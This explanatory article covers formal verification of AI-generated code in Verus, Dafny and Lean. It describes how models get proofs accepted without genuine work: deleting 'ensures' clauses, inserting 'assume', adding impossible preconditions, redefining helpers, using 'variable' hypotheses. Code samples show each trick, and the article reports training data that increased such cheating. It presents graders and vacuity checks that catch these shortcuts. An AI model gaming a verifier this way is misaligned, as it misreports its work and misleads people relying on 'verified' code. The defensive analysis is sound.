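# Vacuous specifications and proof shortcuts in AI-generated verified code

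## What a verifier's approval means and what it takes on trust

Formal verification means proving that a program meets its specification, a written statement of what the program must do, and having a computer check the proof. Unlike testing, which tries only some inputs, a proof covers every input the specification allows. For decades, few experts could write such proofs and each took a long time, so few programs had one. Language models now write the code and the proof together, and often the specification too, and a tool accepts or rejects the result.

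A verifier's acceptance means only that one logical statement follows from some others, which is less than the word "verified" suggests. If a model wrote any of these statements, the acceptance may give very little assurance to the person who has to run the program.

### Contracts and loop invariants

A specification is usually a contract. The precondition is what a caller must make sure is true before calling a function, and the postcondition is what will then be true when the function returns. In Verus, a verifier for Rust code, the precondition follows the keyword `requires` and the postcondition follows `ensures`.

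*Preconditions (requires clauses)*, a chapter of Verus' official guide, uses a function called `octuple` that multiplies an 8-bit integer by eight. The integer can hold only values from −128 to 127, so Verus rejects the function until its author adds the precondition `-16 <= x1 < 16`. The function then passes, and Verus rejects a call with the argument 20. Verus also rejects a caller's assertion that passing in 10 gives 80, even though this is true, because it checks each function separately and uses only `octuple`'s contract when checking the caller. Once the author adds `ensures x8 == 8 * x1` to that contract, the assertion passes.

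So the caller must satisfy a function's precondition, and the function's body can assume it. Dafny, an older language with a built-in verifier, works the same way. According to the *Specifications* chapter of its reference manual, Dafny checks preconditions at every call and lets the called function assume them. If the author writes no precondition, Dafny uses `true`, which every input satisfies.

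Logicians write the whole claim as $\{P\}\ C\ \{Q\}$, which means that if $P$ holds before the code $C$ runs, and $C$ finishes, then $Q$ holds afterwards. Without a separate proof that $C$ terminates, the claim is only partial correctness, which a program that runs forever satisfies.

A verifier cannot step through a loop when the number of rounds is unknown, so the author also supplies a loop invariant, a statement that holds before the first round and after each one. Once the loop ends, the verifier has only the invariant to describe what the loop did. Much of the work in proving small programs is finding an invariant strong enough to be useful.

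### Two routes to acceptance

Dafny and Verus are auto-active verifiers: they turn annotated code into logical formulas and hand these to an automatic solver. Hance, Elbeheiry and colleagues (2026), in *VerusBelt*, describe the steps for Verus. Rust's own type checker goes over the function first. Verus then works backwards from the postcondition to the weakest precondition, which is the least that must be true at the start for $Q$ to be true at the end, and forms the claim that the stated precondition implies it:

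$$P \Rightarrow wp(C, Q)$$

A solver, usually Z3, looks for values that would make this implication false. If it proves that none exist, Verus counts the function as verified. The solver may also stop without an answer, in which case Verus reports an error even though the claim could be true. A successful run on a one-function file ends with the line `verification results:: 1 verified, 0 errors`, which gives the number of functions verified but not what their specifications required.

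In the proof assistants Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle, by contrast, the specification is a theorem, and a person or a model builds the proof step by step, usually with small search programs called tactics. A small core, called the kernel, then checks the finished proof against the rules of the logic. The search doesn't have to be reliable, because the kernel rejects any proof that contains a wrong step.

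That security takes effort. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 77 textbook algorithms, with matching specifications in three languages. Gemini-3 Flash, now an older model, produced solutions that passed verification for 56% of the algorithms in Dafny, 26% in Verus and 9% in Lean. Dafny's solver fills in many steps that must be written out in Lean.

Verifying with a solver takes less effort, but more has to be taken on trust. The trusted base of a verified program is everything that has not been proved but must be correct for the verification to hold. Verus has a large one. In *VerusBelt*, Hance and colleagues list the code that translates Rust source to formulas, all of which is trusted, and the solvers, which are unverified and produce no proof that a second program could check. Verus also assumes the behaviour of common library types, such as growable arrays and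 hash maps. It deletes contracts, assertions and other proof-only code before compiling, so a bug in the deletion could make the running program differ from the one Verus checked. The paper proves in Rocq that a significant part of Verus's type system is sound, but the proof does not cover the implementation.

Users can enlarge the trusted base. Verus' *Calling unverified code from verified code* describes an attribute that makes the verifier accept a function's contract and ignore its body, and Verus' *assume_specification* describes a directive that does the same for a function in somebody else's library. Both have legitimate uses, because no project verifies everything it calls. Projects can disclose what they trust, as the storage system VeriBetrFS, written in Dafny, does. Each Dafny file's extension marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the documentation lists the trusted base, which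 includes all the trusted files and the Dafny verifier.

The trusted base of a proof assistant includes the kernel, the axioms the proof uses and every definition in the theorem's statement, but not the proof search or the tactics. If the code is meant to be run, the trusted base also includes every step between the definitions in the logic and the program on the machine. A file can compile in Lean without containing a complete proof. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vero*, a benchmark of verified software projects, that Lean accepts both `sorry`, its marker for a missing proof, and any axiom the author declares.

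The choice of trusted base can change how many proofs are accepted. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that one configuration, running the model Opus 5, solved all 100 tasks in a set of Lean software proofs under the benchmark's own rules, but only 89 under a stricter policy on which axioms a proof may use. The other eleven fail the stricter policy because they use axioms it does not allow, whether or not they contain mistakes.

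### One function, four approvals

Di, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*, trained a model to write Verus proofs and print some of the bad ones they had to filter out. One concerns a function, `below_threshold`, that takes a list `l` and a limit `t` and returns whether every element of the list is below the limit. Here it is with an honest proof:

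```
fn below_threshold(l: &[i32], t: i32) -> (result: bool)
    ensures
        result == forall|i: int| 0 <= i < l.len() ==> l[i] < t,
{
    for i in 0..l.len()
        invariant
            forall|j: int| 0 <= j < i ==> l[j] < t,
    {
        if l[i] >= t {
            return false;
        }
    }
    true
}
```

The postcondition requires the result to be true exactly when every element in the list is below `t`. The invariant is that every element visited so far is below `t`. It holds before the first round because no elements have been visited. If it holds at the start of a round and the function does not return during that round, the current element is also below `t`, so the invariant still holds. After the last round it covers the whole list, so `true` is the right answer. If the function returns early, it has found an element that is not below `t`, so `false` is right. The solver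 confirms each of these steps by itself. If the author had typed `>` instead of `>=`, the invariant would fail for a list containing `t` itself, and Verus would reject the function.

The second version has a postcondition that is always true:

```
fn below_threshold(l: &[i32], t: i32) -> (result: bool)
    ensures
        result == true || result == false,
{
    true
}
```

The function ignores its list. Every true-or-false value meets the postcondition, so Verus has nothing to object to.

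The third is the one that Di and colleagues print. The postcondition is back in full strength and the loop is there, but the invariant has gone:

```
fn below_threshold(l: &[i32], t: i32) -> (result: bool)
    ensures
        result == forall|i: int| 0 <= i < l.len() ==> l[i] < t,
{
    for i in 0..l.len() {
        if l[i] >= t {
            return false;
        }
    }
    assume(forall|i: int| 0 <= i < l.len() ==> l[i] < t);
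    true
}
```

The `assume` line makes the solver accept without proof the fact that the loop was supposed to establish. The code is correct and the fact is true at that line, but Verus has not checked this. If `>=` were changed to `>`, Verus would still accept the function, even though it would return `true` for a list containing only 5 with the limit 5.

In the fourth version the specification keeps its full postcondition and gains a precondition that no input meets:

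```
fn below_threshold(l: &[i32], t: i32) -> (result: bool)
    requires
        100 < t,
        t < 10,
    ensures
        result == forall|i: int| 0 <= i < l.len() ==> l[i] < t,
{
    true
}
```

Either line alone could pass for a sensible limit on `t`, but Verus requires both at once, and no number is both above 100 and below 10. Verus assumes the precondition when it checks the body, and any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption.

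Verus reports one function verified and no errors for each of the four versions. The solver is correct each time, because Verus checks an implication and the implication holds in all four. In the honest version, it holds because of what the code does. In the second, it holds because the right-hand side is always true; in the third, because the left-hand side already contains the right-hand side; and in the fourth, because the left-hand side is false.

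The three bad versions do different amounts of damage in a larger program. The contract of the second establishes nothing useful about the answer, so a verified caller that depends on the answer will fail verification, and somebody may notice. A verified call to the fourth also fails, because the caller cannot prove the precondition. Ordinary Rust code can still call it, since the contract is gone by the time the program runs, and will get `true` for any list. The third is the worst in a verified project because its contract is strong and looks right, so every caller may build on it. Any error behind the `assume` then spreads to proofs that contain no `assume`.

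### Seven classes of shortcut

There are more ways to get an artifact accepted without the intended proof than the four versions show. The table groups these shortcuts by what goes wrong, because that determines which check could catch them.

| Class | What goes wrong | How it could look in `below_threshold` |
|---|---|---|
| Changed statement | The artifact proves something other than the statement its author had to prove | The `ensures` clause is missing from the submission |
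| Vacuous specification | The specification holds without constraining the program | Any true-or-false answer meets the postcondition |
| Contradictory assumptions | The facts taken as given cannot all be true | `t` must be above 100 and below 10 |
| Escape hatch | A language feature makes the verifier accept something without proof | `assume` before the last line |
| Missing termination | The program never reaches the point where the postcondition applies | An endless loop before the last line |
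| Misleading definition | A name in the specification does not mean what a reader takes it to mean | The postcondition uses a helper `is_below(x, t)` that is always true |
| Flaw in the checker | The translation, the solver or the kernel accepts a false proof | Possibly nothing unusual in the file |

The classes overlap only when a precondition is impossible. Such a precondition is a contradiction among assumptions, and it also makes the specification vacuous because no case satisfies it. Contradictions can also occur in an axiom or in the assumed contract of a library function, and the specification may then appear correct.

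A model can change the statement it was asked to prove with a very small edit. In another listing from Di and colleagues, the task was to prove that a set containing exactly the natural numbers below some bound is finite and has that bound as its size. The model deleted the word `ensures`, so the two conclusions became part of the list of preconditions above them. The proof was then easy to complete because its conclusions were already assumed. The edited file is still valid Verus code. A reader can detect the change only by comparing the file with the original, whereas an `assume` is visible in the file itself.

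One example of missing termination is a function that computes the running maxima of a list, then enters an empty infinite loop just before its return statement. Code after the loop never runs, so the verifier accepts every claim about it as proved. Verus has since begun to require a termination argument for loops.

Misleading definitions are harder for a reader to spot, because the specification can be worded correctly. Ye and colleagues describe a Lean file that redefines "less than or equal" on floating-point numbers so that it holds for every pair. The file contains no axioms or missing proofs, but any specification that uses the symbol on these numbers becomes trivial to prove.

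The last class leaves the fewest signs to look for. *VerusBelt* describes a near miss. Hance and colleagues were working out how to extend Verus to general mutable references, a Rust feature that Verus supports only in part, and the obvious approach was to borrow an earlier project's model. Combined with Verus's proof-only code, that model would have let a user prove that a number equals itself plus one. The researchers found the problem on paper and changed the design. In a released tool, the flaw would have made every other check in the table irrelevant.

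Since no single test covers all seven classes, graders tend to use several. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) describes five checks on finished Lean files. Three are mechanical, and the other two look for proofs that pass those three without being genuine. In one of those two, people read a random sample.

### Why intent does not help

Much of this literature uses the word "cheating", which fits when a model deletes the clause it had to prove but does little to help someone judge the result. The Verus guide recommends `assume` during development. Programmers use it to find which facts the solver still needs, or to stand in for a part they haven't written yet, and remove every `assume` before calling the proof complete. One that a programmer forgot to remove looks the same in the code as one that a model inserted to pass the verifier, and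 it leaves the same gap in the proof.

A verifier may accept a proof that deserves rejection even though the proof involves no trick. One project in *Vero* encodes data in an alphabet of 58 characters, and GPT-5.5 had to prove that converting a number to its character and back returns the same number. It used a Lean command that runs all 58 cases as compiled code. The claim is true and the command is a legitimate part of Lean, but the grader rejects the proof because the kernel never checked those cases, and accepting it would require adding the compiler to the trusted base. Someone willing to trust the compiler could reasonably accept the proof.

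*TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that took a published specification of a leader-election protocol for a group of computers and proved in Verus that no two computers lead in the same term. The proof is valid, but the specification requires a computer to set the collection of messages to two different values at once in order to become a candidate. In any group of two or more, this makes it impossible for any computer to become a candidate, so there is never a leader and the theorem is trivially true. The model did the task correctly, and the error in the specification was presumably accidental, but anyone who relied on the theorem for the safety of a real cluster would be no better off than if a model had faked the proof.

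Intent does matter to someone studying or training the model. Di and colleagues found that if they left such proofs in the training data, the model tended to cheat more and more. But they filter these proofs out without judging intent, by comparing the input program with the output and dropping any output that changes the specification or adds an assumption.

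## Checking that the model proved the statement it was given

If a model alters the statement it has to prove, searching for unproved assumptions or rerunning the kernel will only confirm that the altered statement was proved. The first check is therefore to compare the statement with the original task. In *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*, Di and colleagues report that their models cheated most often by changing the specification.

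### How a statement changes

Suppose a model has to write a function `sort` in Lean and prove this theorem about it:

```
theorem sort_correct (l : List Nat) :
    Ordered (sort l) ∧ SameElements l (sort l)
```

The task supplies the definitions `Ordered` and `SameElements`, and the symbol ∧ means "and". The result must be in ascending order and contain the same numbers as the input.

The crudest change is to drop a conjunct (one side of an "and"). Without `SameElements l (sort l)`, a function that always returns the empty list passes. The model can also add a hypothesis such as `(h : l.length ≤ 1)`. A list with at most one element is already in order, so `sort` can return its input unchanged. Or the model can keep the name `sort_correct` but prove something weaker, such as `sort [] = []`. A grader that only looks for a compiled theorem with the right name will accept this.

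Two other changes leave the text of the theorem alone. If the model edits the helper definition so that `Ordered` is true of every list, a function that returns its input satisfies both halves. The model can also write two lines above the theorem:

```
variable (h : ∀ l, Ordered (sort l) ∧ SameElements l (sort l))
include h
```

The first line declares an assumption, and the second makes Lean add it to the theorems that follow. The theorem now means "if `sort` is correct, then `sort` is correct", and its whole proof is `h l`. A list of the axioms behind the proof shows nothing unusual, because `h` is a hypothesis of the theorem, not an axiom. Rocq's sections and Isabelle's locales also let an author declare shared assumptions in one place. Mathematicians routinely use these features to avoid repeating "let G be a group" in every theorem, so a grader cannot treat their use alone as evidence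 of cheating.

### Pasting the answer into a clean copy

The simplest defence is never to take the statement from the model's files. Vero, the benchmark by Ye and colleagues, works this way.

Vero consists of 43 Lean repositories with 743 functions to implement and 2,705 specifications. Thirteen come from projects already written in Dafny, Verus or Rocq, and thirty from Python code. In proof-only mode, the model receives working code and proves the specifications. In code-and-proof mode, it also writes the code. The researchers ran four configurations of models that now have successors, with 90 minutes per repository: GPT-5.5 at medium and at very high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.8, and Claude Sonnet 5.

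A repository counts as solved only if the model proves every specification in it. GPT-5.5 at very high effort solved 27 repositories in code-and-proof mode and 25 in proof-only mode. Opus 4.8 came next, with 8 and 10. Ten repositories were not solved by any configuration. The strict rule matters a good deal, since the best configuration proved 87% of the individual specifications in code-and-proof mode.

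During a run, the model works in a sandbox that contains the full repository. Pairs of markers in the files enclose the regions that count as its answer. When the run ends, the grader pastes the text between the markers into a fresh copy of the original project and compiles that copy. If the model weakened a specification, edited a helper, relaxed a type signature or deleted a theorem outside the markers, the change stays in the sandbox, so the grader does not have to detect it.

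Strelbytska and colleagues use the same idea when they compare models on their Verus tasks. Each task is a single file with three regions: 755 lines of fixed logical definitions, the problem itself, and an empty proof function. The model returns only the body of that function, and the test program puts the other two regions back before it runs Verus. This also saves money because the model does not have to reproduce the whole file.

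A clean copy restores the text of the statement, but the meaning of that text can depend on the lines around it. The `variable` and `include` lines from the sorting example would still work if an editable region sits above a frozen theorem in the same file. The model can also declare the always-true ordering on floating-point numbers that Ye and colleagues describe. If it gives that declaration a high priority, Lean uses the ordering throughout the repository, even in specifications the model never touched. Vero has a separate layer of checks for such declarations. Unless the grader parses the text before pasting it, the model can also put a closing bracket followed by new declarations in a region meant for a proof body.

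In code-and-proof mode, the model can choose the algorithm. Ye and colleagues found five runs, across three repositories, in which the model replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler, slower one. It proved all 250 specifications in those runs, compared with 201 when it had to verify the original code. These solutions are legitimate because the substitutes behave correctly and the specifications did not include speed requirements. Anyone who needs the original speed has to specify it or test for it separately.

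Freezing the statement also creates a problem if the statement is false, because a model that follows the rules cannot succeed and the grader records the task's error as the model's failure. Vero therefore accepts three kinds of proof that the task is defective: that the supplied code violates the specifications, that no possible implementation satisfies a given specification, or that several specifications can each be satisfied alone but not together. Such proofs are possible because each Vero specification is a statement about an arbitrary set of functions, so a proof can apply it to the model's code, the reference code or every possible implementation. During the benchmark's construction, these proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed.

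A model can avoid a difficult proof by claiming that the task is wrong, if it doesn't have to prove that claim formally. In one run that Strelbytska and colleagues describe, a model declared a property unprovable, then proved it after a reviewing model rejected its argument.

### Comparing the submission with the task

Using a clean copy is awkward when the model has to edit proofs throughout a file or repository. The grader can instead let the model edit freely and compare the result with the original. A plain text comparison would flag every new line of proof, so the tools compare the structure of the code.

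One such tool is lynette, which comes from AutoVerus, an earlier system for generating Verus proofs. It parses the original and the submission into syntax trees and compares the parts the model was not allowed to change. Strelbytska and colleagues added checks to lynette for their longer proofs, where a model works in a repository over many steps. They run the proving model, the reviewing model and the merge scripts under three separate Unix accounts. Only the scripts can merge, and they do so only if the checks and the reviewer both accept the work. The separation matters because the comparison is useless if the model can bypass it or edit the reference copy.

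Di and colleagues publish their own comparison in full as pseudocode. It reduces each function's specification to a hash, a short number computed from a piece of text, and rejects the submission if any hash has changed. Take a small contract:

```
fn larger(a: i32, b: i32) -> (r: i32)
    ensures
        r >= a,
        r >= b,
```

A parser turns the contract into a tree. In simplified form, the top node has the type "postcondition" and two children of the type "comparison". The first comparison has the leaves `r`, `>=` and `a`, and the second has `r`, `>=` and `b`. For a leaf, the algorithm hashes the text. For any other node, it hashes the name of the node's type and then appends the hashes of the children in order. With $h$ for the hash function, the result is

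$$h(\text{postcondition})\;\; h(\text{comparison})\,h(r)\,h(\geq)\,h(a)\;\; h(\text{comparison})\,h(r)\,h(\geq)\,h(b)$$

If the model drops `r >= b`, the last four hashes disappear. If it changes one `>=` to `>`, one hash changes. If it deletes the word `ensures`, "postcondition" disappears from the tree. New line breaks and spaces make no difference, because the tree does not contain them. The algorithm rejects some harmless edits, such as rewriting `r >= a` as `a <= r`, which changes the hash but not the meaning. This matters little to Di and colleagues, who filter millions of training examples and can do without some good ones.

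An implementation of the algorithm has to join the hashes end to end, which the pseudocode writes as a single vertical bar. Many programming languages use that symbol for the bitwise "or" of two numbers. With bitwise "or", `a < b` and `b < a` would get the same hash because the operation ignores order. It also never turns a one back into a zero, so after about fifteen nodes nearly every bit would be one and almost any two contracts would match.

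Several changes get past the comparison even when the joining is done properly. The algorithm takes each function in the original program, finds the function with the same name in the submission, and compares their specifications. It does not check type definitions or constants, which a contract may mention. Verus programs often contain several functions with the same name, such as a `view` for each data type, so a lookup by name alone can pick the wrong one. The algorithm also does not compare executable code, so a model asked to prove an existing program correct could replace the program with an easier one that meets the same contract.

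Helper definitions are the most serious gap. For example, the contract of the running-maxima function requires each output to equal `seq_max` of the inputs so far. The pseudocode does not make clear whether the body of a purely logical function like `seq_max` counts as part of its specification. If it does not, a model could redefine `seq_max` to always return the smallest 32-bit integer and make the main function return a list filled with that number, without changing the hash of the main function's contract.

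The hashes also match when the original contract is too weak. For example, a function that always returns the largest 32-bit integer satisfies the contract for `larger`.

### Lean's comparator

Structural comparisons use source code that the verifier has not yet interpreted, so they can miss `variable` lines and redefined orderings. Lean's comparator tool compares the statements after Lean has interpreted them. The person who sets the task writes a trusted file that contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof, and the model's solution goes in a separate file. Lean expands both theorems so that every hypothesis is written out and every symbol is resolved to a definition. The comparator requires the expanded theorems and the definitions they depend on to match, then re-checks the proof.

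In the sorting example, the `h` from the `variable` line appears in the expanded theorem as an ordinary hypothesis, so the match fails. It also fails if the model edits `Ordered` or if the theorem with the right name states something weaker. But if the model has to write `sort`, the task setter must exempt that function from the comparison. The model's code for `sort` then needs separate checks, as do definitions in general.

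The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious and recommends the comparator tool for any proof that might be. It also warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof but not that the statement is the intended one. In a discussion on the Lean community's chat, Hernández similarly separated proofs that exploit the compiler from theorems whose statement was wrong to begin with, and suggested another tool, SafeVerify, for the exploits (Rute and Hernández, 2025).

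### When the model wrote the statement

All of these defences need a trusted original statement. Often there is none, because the user had only an English description and the model wrote both the formal statement and the proof. Somebody then has to read the formal statement and decide whether it matches the description.

Even the trusted statements in a benchmark may start as a model's drafts. For the Python repositories in Vero, a model drafted specifications in English, a person approved them, and a model then translated them into Lean for another review. Ye and colleagues say the human work took several hours for a simple repository and up to a few days for a difficult one.

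If a formal specification already exists in another language, a conventional program can translate it instead of a model. Strelbytska and colleagues tried both methods on 16,459 pairs of a system description and a property, all written in TLA+, a language for describing distributed systems. The conventional translator produced 5,160 usable Verus problems, and the model-based one produced 12,352. The conventional translator follows fixed rules that a person can inspect once. The model can also repair a description that relies on unstated assumptions, but a repair changes the statement, and a second model is the main check on whether the change was justified.

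Mathematicians met the same difficulty on a large scale in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 papers written by a model, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, explains how to judge such code. It begins with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem written for teaching:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
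```

This statement looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and both sides equal zero when $a = b = c = 0$ and $n = 3$. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, and only an attempt to prove it will fail.

When an error makes a statement too strong to prove, people notice because every proof attempt fails. An error that makes the statement too weak is harder to notice, since the proof gets easier and nothing fails. Models that keep trying until a proof compiles will therefore tend to leave behind errors that weaken the statement.

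Reading the statement can take a lot of work. According to Xena, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code that are not yet in Lean's reviewed mathematics library. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and a reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 sporadic groups, which are exceptional cases in the theorem, and regards the existence of the proof as the best evidence that the statement is right. That argument is reasonable for a complete classification, where a wrong definition would probably make the theorem false, but it is poor for most software specifications, where a missing requirement only makes the proof easier.

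For around 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code (about 13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. In paper 194, for example, OpenAI claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem posed in 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean file is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI published the code alongside the papers without claiming that it covered their main theorems, and Xena suspects that some of the formal versions were unfinished at the time of release. These cases are therefore not evidence that the model cheated or that the company deceived anyone, but they show how easily a reader can wrongly assume that Lean has checked a paper's main result because the paper comes with Lean code.

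The comparator would not have prevented that misreading. OpenAI keeps the Lean statement for paper 194 in a folder named `ComparatorChallenges`, so that statement appears to be the trusted file for the comparison. A match would show that the proof establishes Corollary 5.4, but a reader would still have to open the paper to learn that the corollary is not its main theorem.

### The Navier-Stokes dispute

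A dispute over OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, raises the separate question of whether the Lean code has to follow the written proof or only prove the same conclusion. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recounts that about ten thousand agents proved within 88 hours that a fluid driven by a smooth outside force can develop a singularity, a point at which the smooth solution breaks down. A formal version in Lean took another 17 hours. OpenAI published the Lean code with a 166-page paper.

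People first argued about which statement OpenAI had proved. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, lists several lettered statements in its official description of the problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* quotes the company as saying that it had established statements C and D. Those versions allow an outside force, but most people who speak of the Navier-Stokes problem mean the versions without one. Lean cannot settle which versions people meant. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through a "controversial loophole".

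An expert can settle the narrower question of whether the theorem in the Lean code really is C or D by reading the code. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) notes that, as of 20 September, its author had found no announcement of such a check by anyone outside the company.

The October dispute is about the intermediate steps of the proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) accept that the Lean code establishes the final theorem, but argue that it gives no assurance about the written proof because the Lean proof does not follow the written one.

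In one small example, GPT-6 Astra was asked to turn a written proof that $p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative for $x \geq -1$ into Lean. The written proof factors $p(x)$ as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is wrong because it gives $-1$ at $x = 0$, where $p(x)$ is $1$. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, so the theorem was proved but the written argument was still wrong. Revising a proof until Lean accepts it favours repairing or replacing a faulty step, and Lean cannot detect the change because it has no access to the written text.

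In OpenAI's paper, Lemma 8.6 concerns the equation $N\varphi = F$, where $N$ takes a derivative in a fixed direction on a two-dimensional torus. The lemma bounds the first $m$ derivatives of the solution $\varphi$ by the first $m+4$ derivatives of $F$. The closest Lean theorem needs $m+5$. The difference comes from a sum over the frequencies $k$ that make up $F$. Taking $m$ derivatives multiplies the term for $k$ by up to $(1+|k|)^m$, solving the equation costs another factor of $1+|k|$, and the smoothness of $F$ makes the term shrink like $(1+|k|)^{-(m+4)}$. Together these give

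$$(1+|k|)^{m}\,(1+|k|)\,(1+|k|)^{-(m+4)} = (1+|k|)^{-3}$$

which is small enough for the sum over a two-dimensional grid to be finite. The Lean proof reuses a general result that sums terms with exponent $-4$, so it requires one more derivative of $F$.

The second discrepancy is more substantial. Bastounis and colleagues compare a bound on a pressure term with its Lean counterpart and find that the Lean version is a different inequality, with an additional quantity and a different proof. Neither bound clearly implies the other. The Lean bound is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment in time, while the paper's bound allows for exceptional moments.

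Press coverage made more of this than the researchers did. Reed (2026) uses the word "error" in the headline, *Anders Hansen spots m+4 to m+5 shift in Openai Navier-stokes Proof Error*, but quotes Hansen as saying "We are not saying that the natural-language proof is wrong". A lemma with a stronger hypothesis is not an error if the rest of the Lean proof works with it, and the Lean proof does reach its conclusion. The article includes no reply from OpenAI, and no later reply is known.

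"Mistranslation" is also a debatable word for what happened. OpenAI's repository describes its contents as formalisations of the results in the paper, which does not commit OpenAI to proving them the same way. But Lemma 8.6 is one of those results, so a reader could easily take the description to cover it. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating arbitrary mathematical texts faithfully is harder than any problem a computer can solve, because ordinary mathematical language can be ambiguous. For this one paper, though, they located the two discrepancies with a model's help and confirmed them by hand, work they describe as delicate and slow.

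Bastounis and colleagues point out that if a model translates the Lean proof back into English for comparison with the original text, somebody then has to check both the new translation and the comparison.

How much the dispute matters depends on what a reader wants from the proof. A reader who needs only the final theorem can rely on the Lean code once an expert has confirmed the statement, but one who wants to use Lemma 8.6 with four derivatives has only the written argument for it. Users of verified software are usually like the first reader, because they care what the program does, not how the proof works. They are like the second when they rely on documentation that describes stronger guarantees than the contract contains. If a function is documented as returning a sorted list without duplicates, but its postcondition requires only that the list be sorted, the verifier has not checked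 that duplicates are absent.

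## Testing whether a specification constrains the program

If a model writes both the specification and the code, only a person can decide whether the specification matches what the user wanted. However, a machine can test whether the verifier would also accept a program that does something else. If almost any program would pass, the proof guarantees very little, and the test can show this without anyone reading the specification closely.

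### How a specification can be too weak

The weakest specifications have a postcondition that is always true, such as `ensures true`. Most weak specifications are less obvious. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) includes a Dafny function that takes the heights of the rungs on a ladder and the longest step a climber can manage, and returns how many rungs to add. The function comes from a benchmark that labels its specification "strong", although the only postcondition is that the answer is at least zero.

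Other postconditions cover only part of the result. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) gives the example of a function that returns the elements two arrays have in common. The specification requires every returned element to be in both arrays but doesn't require every shared element to be returned, so a function that always returns an empty list would pass. The fix is to change one `==>` ("implies") to `<==>` ("exactly when") and strengthen the loop invariant to match.

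People make the same mistake in serious projects. Silva and colleagues recount a 2017 study of IronFleet, a verified distributed system, in which Fonseca and colleagues found that the specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. When they switched off the code that discards duplicate requests, the system still verified.

A specification can also repeat the code. If the postcondition defines the right answer by running the same algorithm in the logic, it fixes the output completely, but a mistake in the algorithm appears in both the code and the specification, so the proof still succeeds. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) notes that some specifications in earlier benchmarks do this.

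Finally, the precondition can be so narrow that few inputs satisfy it, as in the earlier sorting theorem restricted to lists of at most one element.

Silva and colleagues give a definition that a machine can work with. For an input $x$, let $A(x)$ be the set of outputs that satisfy the postcondition. The specification is strong if $A(x)$ has exactly one member for every input the precondition allows, and weak if it has more than one member for some allowed input. (A precondition that allows no input at all is a contradiction, which needs a different test.)

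This definition does not always match everyday judgement. A specification that repeats the code counts as strong. So does one with a very narrow precondition, because the definition considers only the inputs that the precondition allows. Some good specifications count as weak, such as one that lets a search function return the position of any matching element. A list with duplicates then has several right answers, and forcing a single one would be a mistake.

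### The origin in hardware verification

Engineers who verify chip designs met this problem in the 1990s. They used model checkers, programs that explore every state a design can reach and report whether a property holds. A typical property is that every request eventually gets a grant:

$$\Box(\text{request} \Rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{grant})$$

Here $\Box$ means "always" and $\Diamond$ means "eventually". If a design error means that no request ever occurs, the property holds and the model checker reports success.

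In 1997, Beer and colleagues at IBM's Haifa laboratory published an automatic test for such cases. It replaces part of the property with "false" and runs the model checker again. In the example this gives $\Box(\text{request} \Rightarrow \text{false})$, which means no request ever occurs. If the design satisfies that too, the part about grants made no difference, and the original property passed vacuously. At IBM, about a fifth of properties passed vacuously in the first runs on a new design, and the cause was always a real problem in the design, the property or the assumed environment. In 1999, Kupferman and Vardi extended the method to a much richer logic, replacing each part with "true" or "false", whichever makes the whole property harder to satisfy.

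The same replacement would show that the leader-election theorem described earlier is vacuous. The theorem states that two leaders in the same term must be the same computer. If "must be the same computer" becomes "false", the new theorem states that there is never a leader, which is also true because no computer can ever become a candidate. A model checker could detect this by exploring a small group of computers, but in Verus somebody has to prove the new theorem.

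IronSpec, a recent tool for Dafny, applies a similar idea to contracts. It strengthens a specification and verifies the unchanged program against the stronger version. If the program still passes, the original specification required less than the program does. According to Amaral and colleagues, IronSpec found two specification faults in 14 methods this way. Most newer tests instead keep the specification and change the proof or the program.

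### Verifying with an empty proof

The cheapest test is to delete the proof and run the verifier. If the theorem still passes, it may have no content.

Strelbytska and colleagues filter their translations from TLA+ to Verus in this way. A TLA+ description of a system has the form

$$Init \wedge \Box[Next]_{vars} \wedge F$$

where $Init$ describes the possible starting states, and $\Box[Next]_{vars}$ requires every step either to be a permitted one or to change nothing. $F$ is a fairness assumption, for example that an action which stays possible eventually happens. The translation expresses this in Verus, using a library of temporal logic adapted from an earlier project, and adds one property. Some properties state that nothing bad ever happens, others that something good eventually does. The file ends with an empty proof function for the theorem that every execution of the system has the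 property.

Verus should report exactly one error for a file whose proof is missing. If it reports none, the solver has proved the theorem without help, and the researchers discard the task as trivial or vacuous.

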